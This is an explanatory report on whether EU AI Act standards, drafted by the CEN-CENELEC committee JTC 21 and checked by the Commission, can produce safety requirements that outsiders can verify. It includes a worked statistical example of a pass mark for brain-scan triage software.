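# Can sector bodies turn the EU AI Act into safety practice that can be checked?

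## Background: how EU product law uses private standards, and where the AI Act fits

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, came into force on 1 August 2024. It is a horizontal law, meaning that it applies across all sectors, whereas most EU safety law deals with one kind of product, such as toys or lifts. Its main requirements are short. For example, a provider (the Act's word for whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name) must make sure that a high-risk system reaches an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act does not specify that level for software that reads chest X-rays or sorts job applications.

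Many of the people who settle what the AI Act requires in practice work outside government. Committees of engineers write technical standards, private companies issue certificates, and public inspectors mostly check products already on sale. The EU took this arrangement from its product law, which has governed toys, machines and medical devices this way for decades. Whether the Act can produce safety that an outsider could check depends a good deal on how that older system works.

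### Essential requirements and voluntary standards

The European Community, the EU's forerunner, at first tried to align national product rules by writing the technical detail into its own directives, one product at a time, which was slow. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985* (1985) introduced the New Approach, under which legislation would state only the essential requirements, the goals a product has to meet. Standards organisations would write the technical means of meeting them. The standards would stay voluntary, but national authorities would have to presume that a product that followed the standards met the law.

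For example, EU law requires that toys for children under three have no parts small enough for a child to swallow or inhale, but it does not specify a test. Under the European toy standard, EN 71, a tester drops each small part into a cylinder roughly the size of a young child's throat, and the toy fails if any part fits entirely inside. A toymaker who follows the standard gets the presumption of conformity, so an authority that wants the toy off the shelves has to show what is wrong with it. A toymaker may meet the requirement some other way, but then has to prove that the toy complies.

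Only a harmonised standard has this effect. A European standards organisation writes such a standard at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to support a particular law. For the standard to have this effect, the Commission must also publish a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

The ministers attached two conditions that matter for AI. First, they wanted the essential requirements to be precise enough to enforce, and for certifiers to apply directly where no standard existed. Second, they left public authorities responsible for safety. Because the law would not, as a rule, require approval before sale, authorities would make spot checks on the market, and under a "safeguard clause" a country could withdraw a dangerous product even if its certificates were in order. The country then had to tell the Commission whether the maker had failed to meet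 the requirements, misapplied the standard, or followed a deficient standard. If the standard was deficient, the Commission could withdraw the reference to it, and products that followed it would no longer be presumed to meet the requirements.

### Assessment, the CE marking and inspection

The 1985 resolution listed the main ways to show that a product conformed: a certificate or test results from an outside body, or the manufacturer's own declaration. The Council took up the wider policy on such checks four years later, in its *Council Resolution 90/C 10/01 of 21 December 1989* (1989) on a "global approach" to conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the law before it goes on sale. In 2008 the EU gathered the system into the New Legislative Framework. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes the framework's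 two parts. One is a decision containing model provisions that lawmakers copy into each product law, so that toys and pressure vessels share the same definitions and assessment procedures. The other is a regulation on accreditation, the public control of the bodies that test and certify. In *Unboxing the EU Product Act* (2026), ECOS, an environmental group that works on standards, counts 30 legal acts aligned with the framework.

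Depending on the product, either the manufacturer or a notified body does the conformity assessment. A notified body is an organisation, usually a private company, that a member state has designated for the task. At the end of this process the product receives the CE marking, which only the manufacturer may affix. *The Blue Guide* (European Commission, 2024) describes the marking as the manufacturer's declaration that the product conforms to all the essential requirements. People often misread it as an official seal of approval, but a phone charger can carry it without anyone outside the firm having checked the product. Where a notified body does check production, its four-digit number appears beside the letters CE.

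Market surveillance, the checking of products already on sale, therefore has to catch whatever the maker got wrong or made up. Authorities may read the paperwork or take the product apart in a laboratory. According to Ashton, they checked only 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 in 2023, and the Commission itself called market surveillance "insufficient".

### "Verifiable" and "paper compliance"

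A claim is verifiable if someone independent of the firm could test it and find it false. For example, a rival firm, a consumer group or a parent could test the claim "No part of this toy fits inside the cylinder" with a plastic tube of the right size. The claim "We designed this toy with children's safety in mind" is not verifiable, because no test could contradict it.

Paper compliance means having the required documents or certificates while the product or practice falls short of what is written in them. For example, a phone charger may have a CE marking and a signed declaration that lists the correct electrical standard, but the gap between its mains side and its low-voltage side is so narrow that the user can get a shock.

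It is hard to say how common this is. Between April and June 2025, authorities examined toys and small electronic devices from four large online marketplaces, and Ashton reports that laboratory testing found 84% of products dangerous. But the authorities chose imports they already thought risky, and Ashton does not say how many had their papers in order. The figure shows that dangerous goods get through, but not whether false paperwork is the reason.

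A requirement can also be easy to check without being important. Online listings in the EU must name a responsible person for the product, which anyone can check by opening the page. When authorities checked nearly 1,700 listings of childcare and gym products in 2026, 42% did not meet the information requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026). But a cot can still collapse even if its listing has all the required information. Requirements are useful when outsiders can check them and they affect whether people get hurt.

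### The AI Act on the same model

The AI Act sorts AI by risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, apps that make fake nude images of real people. It sets disclosure rules for some systems, such as chatbots, and leaves most others alone. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models that other products run on. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and a system can become high-risk in two ways.

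Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk on this route if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of those laws, or is itself such a product, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Software that steers a surgical robot is one example. A feature that only adds convenience does not count unless its failure would endanger someone. The Act's requirements apply directly under the laws in Section A of the annex, but apply under those in Section B only after being written into those laws' own rules.

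Annex III lists uses of AI. Examples on the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, include scoring exams, sorting CVs, credit scoring, and identifying people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. A provider whose system falls under a listed use can still conclude that the system poses no significant risk, but must then document that judgement and register the system. Authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

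For high-risk systems, Articles 9 to 15 play the part that essential requirements play for toys:

- **Article 9, risk management:** the provider identifies the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and keeps doing so for as long as the system is in use.
- **Article 10, data:** the data for training, validation and testing must meet quality criteria, such as being representative enough for the purpose, and the provider must look for harmful biases in them.
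- **Article 11, technical documentation:** before sale, the provider draws up a file from which authorities and notified bodies can judge whether the system complies.
- **Article 12, record-keeping:** the system automatically logs events while it runs.
- **Article 13, transparency:** the provider gives the organisations that use the system instructions which cover its accuracy and its known limits.
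- **Article 14, human oversight:** the design must let people supervise the system, override it and stop it.
- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** the system must reach an appropriate level of each.

Some of these requirements are much easier for an outsider to check than others. A competent engineer with access to the system could find out in an afternoon whether it keeps logs. But nobody can show that a system's accuracy is inappropriate until someone has specified which errors count, on which data, and how many are too many.

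Article 17 adds a duty that applies to the firm rather than the AI system. The provider must run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for design, testing, data handling, records and corrections. The provider may scale these to its size, but they must be rigorous enough for the AI system to comply. An auditor can confirm that staff follow the procedures and still know little about how the AI system behaves.

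Who assesses a system depends on the route. For products under Section A laws, the provider follows the procedure in the product law, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. Where that law lets a maker that has followed harmonised standards skip the notified body, the maker keeps this option only if it has also followed harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them (common specifications), covering all of Articles 8 to 15. Among Annex III systems, notified bodies have a role only for biometric ones. A firm that sells a CV-sorting tool does its own assessment, draws up the declaration and affixes the CE marking, as the charger's maker does.

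None of these requirements is binding yet. The Act originally applied them from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, delayed these dates by 16 and 12 months, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the law firm Cooley sets out. Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and further units of the same type and model can still be sold. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

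The main reason for the delay was that the standards did not exist. The Commission had asked for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025 that it later extended to August 2025. The standards organisations missed both deadlines. By October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, since updated), they had published one standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, and the rest were still in development. The lawmakers also blamed delays in setting up national authorities and rising costs. But the ministers of 1985 wanted requirements that certifiers could apply without a standard, and by postponing, the lawmakers came close to admitting that Articles 9 to 15 do not yet meet that test.

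### Sector bodies and their powers

The missing detail can come from several kinds of sector body, meaning any body that spells out general rules for one industry. They differ in what the law lets them do.

The main standards committees for product law belong to CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations of national standards institutes. The committees cannot make firms follow their standards, and a firm can prove compliance some other way. The Commission decides whether to request a standard and whether to cite it, and it can adopt common specifications where the committees fail to deliver. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the Commission proposed a new regulation in October 2026 with clearer deadlines for the standards it requests, and expects these and other changes to cut the average time for writing a standard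 from six years to four. Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to the regulation.

Sector regulators and EU agencies have public power. A national market surveillance authority can demand documents and order a product off the market, and the EU's aviation safety agency can refuse to certify an aircraft. Agencies also often draft the detailed rules for their industry, but the Commission normally has to adopt these as law before they bind everyone. When the Commission adopts such rules for aviation, it must now take the AI Act's requirements into account. For machinery, it must add AI requirements to the sector law in time for 2 August 2028.

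Trade associations can write codes, which bind the firms that sign them only to the extent that someone enforces them. The AI Act encourages several kinds of code, but following one does not give a firm a presumption of conformity. EU data protection law goes further and has a public authority approve an industry's code, a version of what scholars call enforced self-regulation.

Notified bodies apply the rules to particular products but cannot write them, so they do not belong on this list. How strictly they read a vague requirement can still matter as much as its wording.

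Between the text of the AI Act and an injured person's claim for damages, then, a requirement passes through five steps, and at each one different people hold the evidence that an outsider would need:

1. **Requirement.** Lawmakers state a goal, such as an appropriate level of accuracy.
2. **Standard or code.** A committee, agency or association turns the goal into something that a firm can do and somebody else can test, or leaves it as vague as it was.
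3. **Certificate.** The provider or a notified body puts its name to a finding that the system conforms.
4. **Inspection.** Public authorities check the file, and sometimes the system itself, once it is on the market.
5. **Liability.** After harm, a court decides who pays, and how much the certificate counts for.

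## How a legal requirement becomes a clause that can be tested

A standard for the AI Act starts with the Commission, goes through a drafting committee and the national standards institutes, and then returns to the Commission. At each stage, the people involved can make a clause easier or harder for an outsider to check.

### The Commission's request

The European Commission opens the process with a standardisation request, which lists the legal requirements the standards have to cover. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the request of May 2023, which the Commission sent while the Act was still a proposal. The current request covers ten subjects: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Technical documentation has no standard of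 its own, so the committee has to cover it in the others, mainly the one on quality management.

On paper, the request favours testable clauses, since it requires the standards to include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. Its section on accuracy is more careful than the Act. It defines accuracy as the system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, and distinguishes this from statistical accuracy, the share of right answers. The distinction is sensible because if 20 out of 1,000 head scans show bleeding, a program that never flags anything is right 98% of the time.

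But a committee could satisfy the request and still let each provider choose its own pass mark. Providers must "select, declare, and reliably measure" their own accuracy metrics and levels, while the standard has to supply metrics and defined levels for particular systems only "where justified".

The committee may build on international standards if they are compatible with the Act. For the Act's quality management duty, the European Commission asked for a new standard instead of relying on ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The Commission explains on its page about AI standards that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match what the Act requires.

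### Drafting, enquiry and the vote that can be skipped

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee of experts they had set up in June 2021. Its working groups write a draft, which carries the prefix "prEN" and goes out for public enquiry. The national standards institutes collect comments and vote. According to Smith's newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the enquiry on the quality management draft ran for 12 weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Another 17 organisations with partner or liaison status could comment.

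Normally the committee then works through the comments, and the national institutes vote again on a final text, prefixed "FprEN". This formal vote is their last chance to reject it. In October 2025, after the Commission's August deadline had passed, the technical boards that run CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure for the AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that the boards asked JTC 21 to have a small group of its active experts finish the six most delayed drafts. If the enquiry result is positive, CEN and CENELEC can now publish without the formal vote and leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard.

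The enquiry is the stage at which outsiders can object that a clause can't be checked. Under the faster procedure, a draft can pass and take legal effect with that objection unresolved until a later edition. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and the working groups still see each draft before it goes to enquiry.

To free up time, the boards had also stopped registering new proposals that were not directly linked to the Commission's request. The European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) dates this decision to 30 September and reports that the boards accepted that some of these proposals met a market need. ETUC also reported that by December JTC 21 had a new timetable with strict time limits for dealing with comments.

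### Publication and citation: EN 18286

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the first AI Act standard to complete the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 gave it legal effect from 14 October by citing it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Just under a year passed between the start of the enquiry and the citation. EN 18286 seems to have followed the ordinary route, since CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a May 2026 draft on logging, refers to it as "FprEN 18286".

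Before citing a standard, the Commission checks whether it satisfies the requirements it aims to cover. Under the European Commission's *OJEU CITATION EC CHECKLIST*, a cited standard gives a presumption of conformity only with the legal requirements it covers. Each harmonised standard therefore has an annex, called Annex ZA in the AI standards, that matches its clauses to articles of the law.

Outsiders also need to be able to read the clauses, but standards institutes normally sell them. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. In its request for the AI standards, the Commission accepts that people may ask for them under the EU's access-to-documents law.

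EN 18286 is a management standard. Its enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers management's responsibilities, staff competence, design, verification, data management, suppliers, monitoring after sale and serious incident reporting. It treats quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. A medical device maker that follows ISO 13485, the quality management standard for its industry, can add the new requirements to its existing system.

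ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, helped to write the standard. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC welcomed it for turning legal requirements into practical processes "which can be verified". The processes can be verified, but whether firms with good processes also build safer AI is an empirical question.

### Does the presumption reach Article 17?

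EN 18286 was written for Article 17, the duty to run a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents the standard as a clearer route to showing conformity with that article, and Smith described the draft as intended to give a presumption of conformity. The wording of the Act, however, suggests that the standard does not give that presumption for Article 17.

For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) applies the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III (Articles 8 to 15). Article 17 is in Section 3, which covers providers' obligations, so the presumption does not appear to extend to it. The European Commission seems to have read the Act the same way in its 2025 request, where it links the presumption to Articles 9 to 15 in one recital and asks for standards on Article 17 in another without mentioning a presumption.

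The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 made this less clear, but the better reading is that following EN 18286 gives a firm no presumption of conformity with Article 17, even though the Official Journal cites the standard. The regulation added a passage to Article 40(2) under which the Commission must request standards to "facilitate the joint compliance and presumption of conformity" with Sections 2 and 3 and with the sector product laws. Someone defending a presumption for Article 17 could argue that lawmakers would hardly have mentioned Section 3 there unless they thought the presumption could cover it. But the passage only tells the Commission what to request, and the lawmakers left Article 40(1), which creates the presumption, unchanged even though they were already amending Article 40.

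Article 11, on technical documentation, may be a partial exception. It is in Section 2, and the Commission wanted the quality management standard to cover much of what the article requires. If Annex ZA matches a clause of the standard to Article 11, the presumption of conformity can apply there.

An inspector who finds EN 18286 in place will probably be satisfied, but may still ask the firm to prove that its system meets Article 17, without first finding a fault in it. The standard alone also does not let the maker of a Section A product, such as a lift, skip the notified body, because it does not cover everything in Section 2.

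### Where the other drafts stand

Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité, counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. The published ones include technical reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but EN 18286 is the only one that the Commission has cited. The other main subjects of the request are further behind:

- Risk management (Article 9): CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), numbered prEN 18228, went to public enquiry in May 2026.
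- Data (Article 10): JTC 21 published a technical report on data governance in 2024, which gives no presumption. The standard is still in development.
- Logging (Article 12): prEN 18229-1 went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027.
- Cybersecurity (Article 15): CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, numbered prEN 18282, went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, with publication planned for 12 January 2027.
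- Accuracy and robustness (Article 15): JTC 21 had planned to treat both in one document, prEN 18229-2. The German standards institute's project page, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, now shows accuracy as a separate Part 4, begun on 4 August 2026. DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", with an abstract about transparency.
- Conformity assessment: prEN 18285, in progress since October 2024, will cover both assessment by the provider and assessment by a notified body, according to DIN.

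The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, three months before the planned publication of the logging standard, so the Commission will presumably have to extend the request. The risk management and logging drafts also make each other's standards part of their own requirements, although the Commission had told the committee to avoid such chains.

The accuracy standard is the most worrying because it may not be in place when the Annex III rules apply in December 2027. If it takes as long as EN 18286 did to get from enquiry to citation, its enquiry has to open by mid-December 2026, four months after the project began, to meet that date. Skipping the formal vote would save some time. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, has already published a non-binding guide to the accuracy requirement.

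### Procedures, disclosures and measured results

The clauses in these drafts differ in what an outsider can check. Some require the firm to follow a procedure. For example, the CEN-CENELEC draft on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". An auditor can check that the criteria exist and that staff applied them, but two providers of the same product could set limits ten times apart and both comply.

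Other clauses require a disclosure. Defensive techniques are not equally mature for every type of AI, so the CEN-CENELEC draft on cybersecurity allows the provider to use another measure where a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. An expert who reads the justification can judge its quality, but customers and independent researchers will usually not see the documentation.

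The third kind of clause requires a result that someone can measure. The CEN-CENELEC draft on logging requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. A tester can run the system, trigger an event and look for the entry. The result is a yes or no rather than a number, but the firm cannot pass the test by explanation alone.

The provider still decides how much of the system's operation must be traceable, based partly on its own evaluation of the hazardous situations it has identified. If the harm in one of those situations would be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify and attribute that harm. If the provider overlooks the hazard, the longer retention period doesn't apply.

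The cybersecurity draft could go further, since it has a chapter on testing. The chapter covers resistance to poisoned training data and adversarial inputs (inputs designed to make a model err), as well as red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker. It ends with a clause on acceptance criteria. If the provider sets those criteria itself, though, the chapter prescribes a testing procedure without fixing what counts as a pass.

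### Why the drafts avoid numbers

The drafters have some good reasons for this. The small-parts cylinder for toys works because children's throats do not change from year to year, but attacks on AI systems do, and a system that withstands every known adversarial input may fail against a new one months later. The cybersecurity draft therefore does not guarantee protection against all attacks. The Commission's request also ties the standards to the generally acknowledged state of the art, meaning accepted good practice, which need not include research that is still experimental. If a committee fixed a number too early, firms might tune their systems to it, and they would still have the presumption of conformity after the test had become useless.

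Fundamental rights are even harder to turn into testable clauses. The drafts define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which suits a lift that might fall. But they also count interference with fundamental rights as harm, even when it is intangible or the person never notices it. A job applicant who never learns that a CV-sorting tool ranked her last cannot report it, so nobody can count such cases reliably. Protection also varies, which the risk management draft covers in an annex section. A pass mark for discrimination would also imply that some discrimination is acceptable.

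These arguments are strong against a single number for all high-risk AI, but much weaker against a number for one use. JTC 21's accuracy standard is "not specific to any particular sector", according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme for standards experts. No figure could suit both X-ray software and exam scoring. But radiologists can already establish whether a patient's brain is bleeding, and a sector committee that knows this use can decide how many missed cases are too many.

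The Commission's request permits "vertical specifications" for particular sectors, and the new passage in Article 40(2) requires the Commission to request standards that serve both the AI Act and a sector law. But the sector-specific work is still missing, and the pause on proposals unrelated to the request cannot have helped.

A sector standard could make some of the requirements on fundamental rights testable. A standard for CV-sorting tools, for example, could limit the gap between the rates at which a tool wrongly rejects qualified men and qualified women. An outsider could test whether a tool met the limit. Meeting it would not prove that the tool is lawful, and the drafters would have to make sure that Annex ZA did not imply that it did. But hiring has no product law of its own, and so no established committee to write the clause. Biometrics is the only use listed in Annex III that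 the request singles out for possible specifications.

### An example: software that flags brain scans

Suppose a sector standard covers software that flags suspected bleeding on head scans in emergency departments, so that a radiologist looks at those scans first. One clause might require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to be at least 90%.

Sensitivity is the share of scans with bleeding that the software flags. The clause uses an interval because any test uses a sample of patients, and another sample would give a slightly different score. The 95% interval is, roughly, the range of true sensitivities that are compatible with the result. One common way to calculate it is the Wilson formula. With p as the observed share, n as the number of scans with bleeding and z = 1.96, the lower end is:

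(p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Changing the minus sign before z√ to a plus gives the upper end. Some possible results:

| Bleeds flagged | Score | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 of 200 | 95% | 91.0% to 97.3% | Pass |
| 188 of 200 | 94% | 89.8% to 96.5% | Fail |
| 48 of 50 | 96% | 86.5% to 98.9% | Fail |
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 92.9% to 100% | Pass |

The software that caught 48 of 50 bleeds scored higher than the one that caught 190 of 200, but it fails because a high score on only 50 patients could too easily be luck. A larger sample also makes a good product more likely to pass. Software with a true sensitivity of 95% would pass about 70% of the time on 200 bleeds, but only about 8% of the time on 50, because it would have to catch all 50.

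The clause is still incomplete. It needs a limit on false alarms as well as a sensitivity requirement, because a program that flags every scan catches 200 bleeds out of 200 and passes, but doesn't help the radiologist decide what to read first. It also has to name the formula for the interval. With a simpler textbook formula, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, the lower end for 48 of 50 is 90.6%, and the same software passes. Finally, somebody has to decide which scans really show bleeding, for example a panel of three radiologists who have not seen the software's output.

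The result also depends on which patients are in the test. Suppose 150 of the 200 bleeds are large and 50 are small, and the software catches 149 of the large ones and 41 of the small ones. It passes with a total of 190, although it misses nearly one in five of the small bleeds, which are probably the ones a tired doctor would miss too. The clause could specify the mix of bleed sizes, patient ages and scanner types, or set a separate pass mark for small bleeds.

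The required interval already makes it harder to pass with a small sample, but a firm can still pass with as few as 35 bleeds if the software catches them all, and it could easily find 35 obvious ones. The clause should set a minimum, say 200 bleeds, and require the firm to commit to a number before testing starts. Otherwise the firm can keep adding patients and stop as soon as the result is good enough.

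Finally, the clause has to settle who holds the test data. Software with a true sensitivity of 90% has less than a 2% chance of passing on 200 bleeds. If the firm holds the data, it can retest on fresh samples, and over 20 samples the chance of at least one pass rises to about 29%. Some of the test scans may also have ended up in the training data. In either case, the authority would receive a file with a single result and no sign of the problem.

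If a hospital group or a notified body held the scans and ran the software itself, neither trick would work. This costs money, because someone has to collect the scans, protect the patients' privacy and pay the radiologists. The holder would also have to replace the scans from time to time, since a firm learns a little from every failed attempt. But an inspector could then repeat the test after the firm updated the software, which the firm's own file doesn't allow.

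## Who writes the standards and who checks them

Somebody would have to choose the 90% pass mark in the brain-scan clause. Statisticians can calculate the confidence interval, but a 90% pass mark would allow software that misses nearly one bleed in ten, and a patient, a hospital and a software company might each prefer a different number. For AI standards, the members of JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, make such choices. The committee does not publish its membership list. The European Commission then decides whether the resulting standard gets legal effect.

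### Who sits on JTC 21

Members usually join the committee through a national standards institute, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. A company pays the institute a membership fee and can then ask to join its delegation. It can do this in every country where it has a branch, according to Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC and was interviewed for Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025).

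JTC 21 drafts its standards in five working groups, where members speak for themselves and their employers rather than for a country. The national institutes vote only when a draft is ready, so a company with good drafters can shape the text long before the vote.

Consultants also take part and do not have to declare publicly whom they represent. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that large corporations pay consultants to join institutes in countries where they have no office.

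Consumers, workers and small firms could rarely afford to take part on their own, so the EU funds four organisations to represent these groups and environmental interests in standardisation. The European Commission puts its average annual operating grants at €1.37 million for ANEC (consumers), €833,000 for ECOS (environment) and €366,000 for ETUC (trade unions). Small Business Standards (SBS) received €1.65 million in project grants. This money has to cover work on standards for every kind of product, including AI.

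These organisations have some influence on JTC 21. SBS leads the working group responsible for EN 18286 and the drafts on risk management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, while ECOS mostly observes. Other non-profit groups also attend. The committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen had about 200 participants from 22 European countries. ETUC noted that they included Equinet, the network of national equality bodies, and the 5Rights Foundation, which works on children's rights online.

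### Counting the members

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to work out the membership from outside. It searched online, especially on LinkedIn, for people who said they were involved in JTC 21, and found 143:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
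| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European firms had one representative, while Microsoft and IBM had four each.

This method only finds people who advertise their role, which consultants have a commercial reason to do and civil servants may not. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200, so the search missed at least 57 people. If the true total was 200, corporations and consultancies could have made up between 39% of the committee (if none of the missing people worked for them) and 68% (if all of them did). The count alone cannot prove that industry had a majority, but the Commission conceded in the same response that it did.

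A year later the European Commission gave a different account. A questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025 showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

Both counts could be right. The committee may have changed, those who answered may differ from those who didn't, and some of the "independents" may be consultants whom Corporate Europe Observatory would have counted with industry. Outsiders can't check, because CEN-CENELEC keeps the results on its internal platform. Even the Commission can't settle this from the membership list there, which shows the national institute that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

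The numbers are also only a rough guide to influence, because the working groups proceed by consensus. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries voiced much the same opinion and turned out to have the same line manager. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, said that drafting often starts from an empty page and a call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can send it in as the starting point for everyone else. The company then has less to change if the final standard stays close to its policy.

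These are critics' recollections, and outsiders can't check them against the minutes. But Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee, also said that many stakeholders prefer standards about best practice to enforceable requirements. The drafters have good reasons for avoiding numbers, as the last section explained, but his remark suggests that some members also have an interest in doing so.

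### What the Commission checks

In February 2026 the European Commission described its role in a reply to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission writes the request that starts the process, and seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the AI Office's regulation and compliance unit. They explain the Act and point out problems, but they have no vote and do not draft. CEN and CENELEC must also report every six months, including on how they have involved small firms and societal groups.

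In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts at once. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Later that year the Commission told the cybersecurity group what its draft still lacked, and the group began a comprehensive rewrite, according to ETUC. The Commission also promised to assess every requested standard before its public enquiry.

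Once a standard is finished, the Commission assesses it against a checklist that it agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Several criteria would favour outside checking if the Commission applied them strictly:

- The text should leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way.
- Requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the firm's competence or resources.

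EN 18286 is a management standard, so it fits the last criterion badly. The Commission cited it anyway, presumably because Article 17 regulates the firm too. The accuracy standard will be a better test. A clause that lets each provider choose its own pass mark leaves much room for arbitrary choices, but the Commission's request allows such clauses, so the Commission would find it awkward to refuse the standard on that ground.

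For other product laws, the Commission has often paid outside consultants to make this assessment. For AI it relies on the AI Office, with help from the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service. These officials know the Act well, but the unit that has spent years advising the committee will also judge the committee's work. Having told the drafters what to fix, it may find it hard to reject their revised drafts.

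The Commission sees this closeness as a strength. It told the Ombudsman that standards often failed the assessment when it relied on consultants, and that officials in the room can now spot faults early. That is plausible, but more lenient assessment would also produce fewer rejections. The Commission's reply gives no figures on how often standards failed under any product law, which might help distinguish the two explanations. A useful record would list how many standards the Commission refused under each law, why it refused them, and how long the rest waited for citation.

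After the Commission cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection if it thinks the standard does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission, which approved the standard, then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Consumer groups and rival companies can't start this procedure.

In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write common specifications, though it was considering guidance to fill the gaps and said it would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. This weakens its bargaining position, because everyone on the committee knows that if the Commission refused the accuracy standard in the autumn of 2027, providers would face the December deadline with neither a standard nor a substitute.

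Common specifications would not necessarily be more open to scrutiny either. Sweden's trade board, Kommerskollegium, recommends them in *Common Specifications* only for well-defined exceptional cases, and wants clearer safeguards for transparency, inclusiveness and legitimacy in how the EU drafts them.

### James Elliott Construction and Public.Resource.Org

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice bear on how much responsibility the Commission has for the standards and how much of them the public may read.

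In the 2016 case *James Elliott Construction*, a builder sued the supplier of crushed rock laid under a Dublin youth centre after the floors and walls cracked. A harmonised standard covered the rock, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a standard written by a private body. The Court of Justice held that it could, because a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published forms part of EU law. It pointed to the Commission's control over the process, including its "detailed monitoring" of the standards organisations.

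A national court that is unsure what a clause in an AI standard means can therefore ask the Court of Justice, so the committee's interpretation is not final. This helps only if the clause has some content. Judges can interpret "at least 90%", but they have much less to work with in a clause that tells the provider to set suitable criteria. The Court did not have to decide whether it could strike down a standard that falls short of the law.

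The judgment made it harder for the Commission to disclaim responsibility for the standards. In January 2025 the Commission wrote that it was "not responsible for the content" CEN and CENELEC produce, or for how they produce it. European Ombudsman Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with the case law in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened her inquiry. The Commission then accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and assess the final drafts, but it still maintains that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law.

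The ruling on access from the last section, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), began when two non-profit groups asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court put disclosure first, partly because people may need to read a standard to check whether a product complies with the law.

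The European Commission reads the ruling narrowly. Only cited standards have legal effect, so in the Commission's view drafts, agendas and minutes are not part of EU law. It also holds that it must refuse to release them where disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. On this reading, the public gains a right to see the text only when it is hardest to change. The public enquiry lets people see a draft earlier, but that draft does not show who proposed a clause or which alternatives the group rejected.

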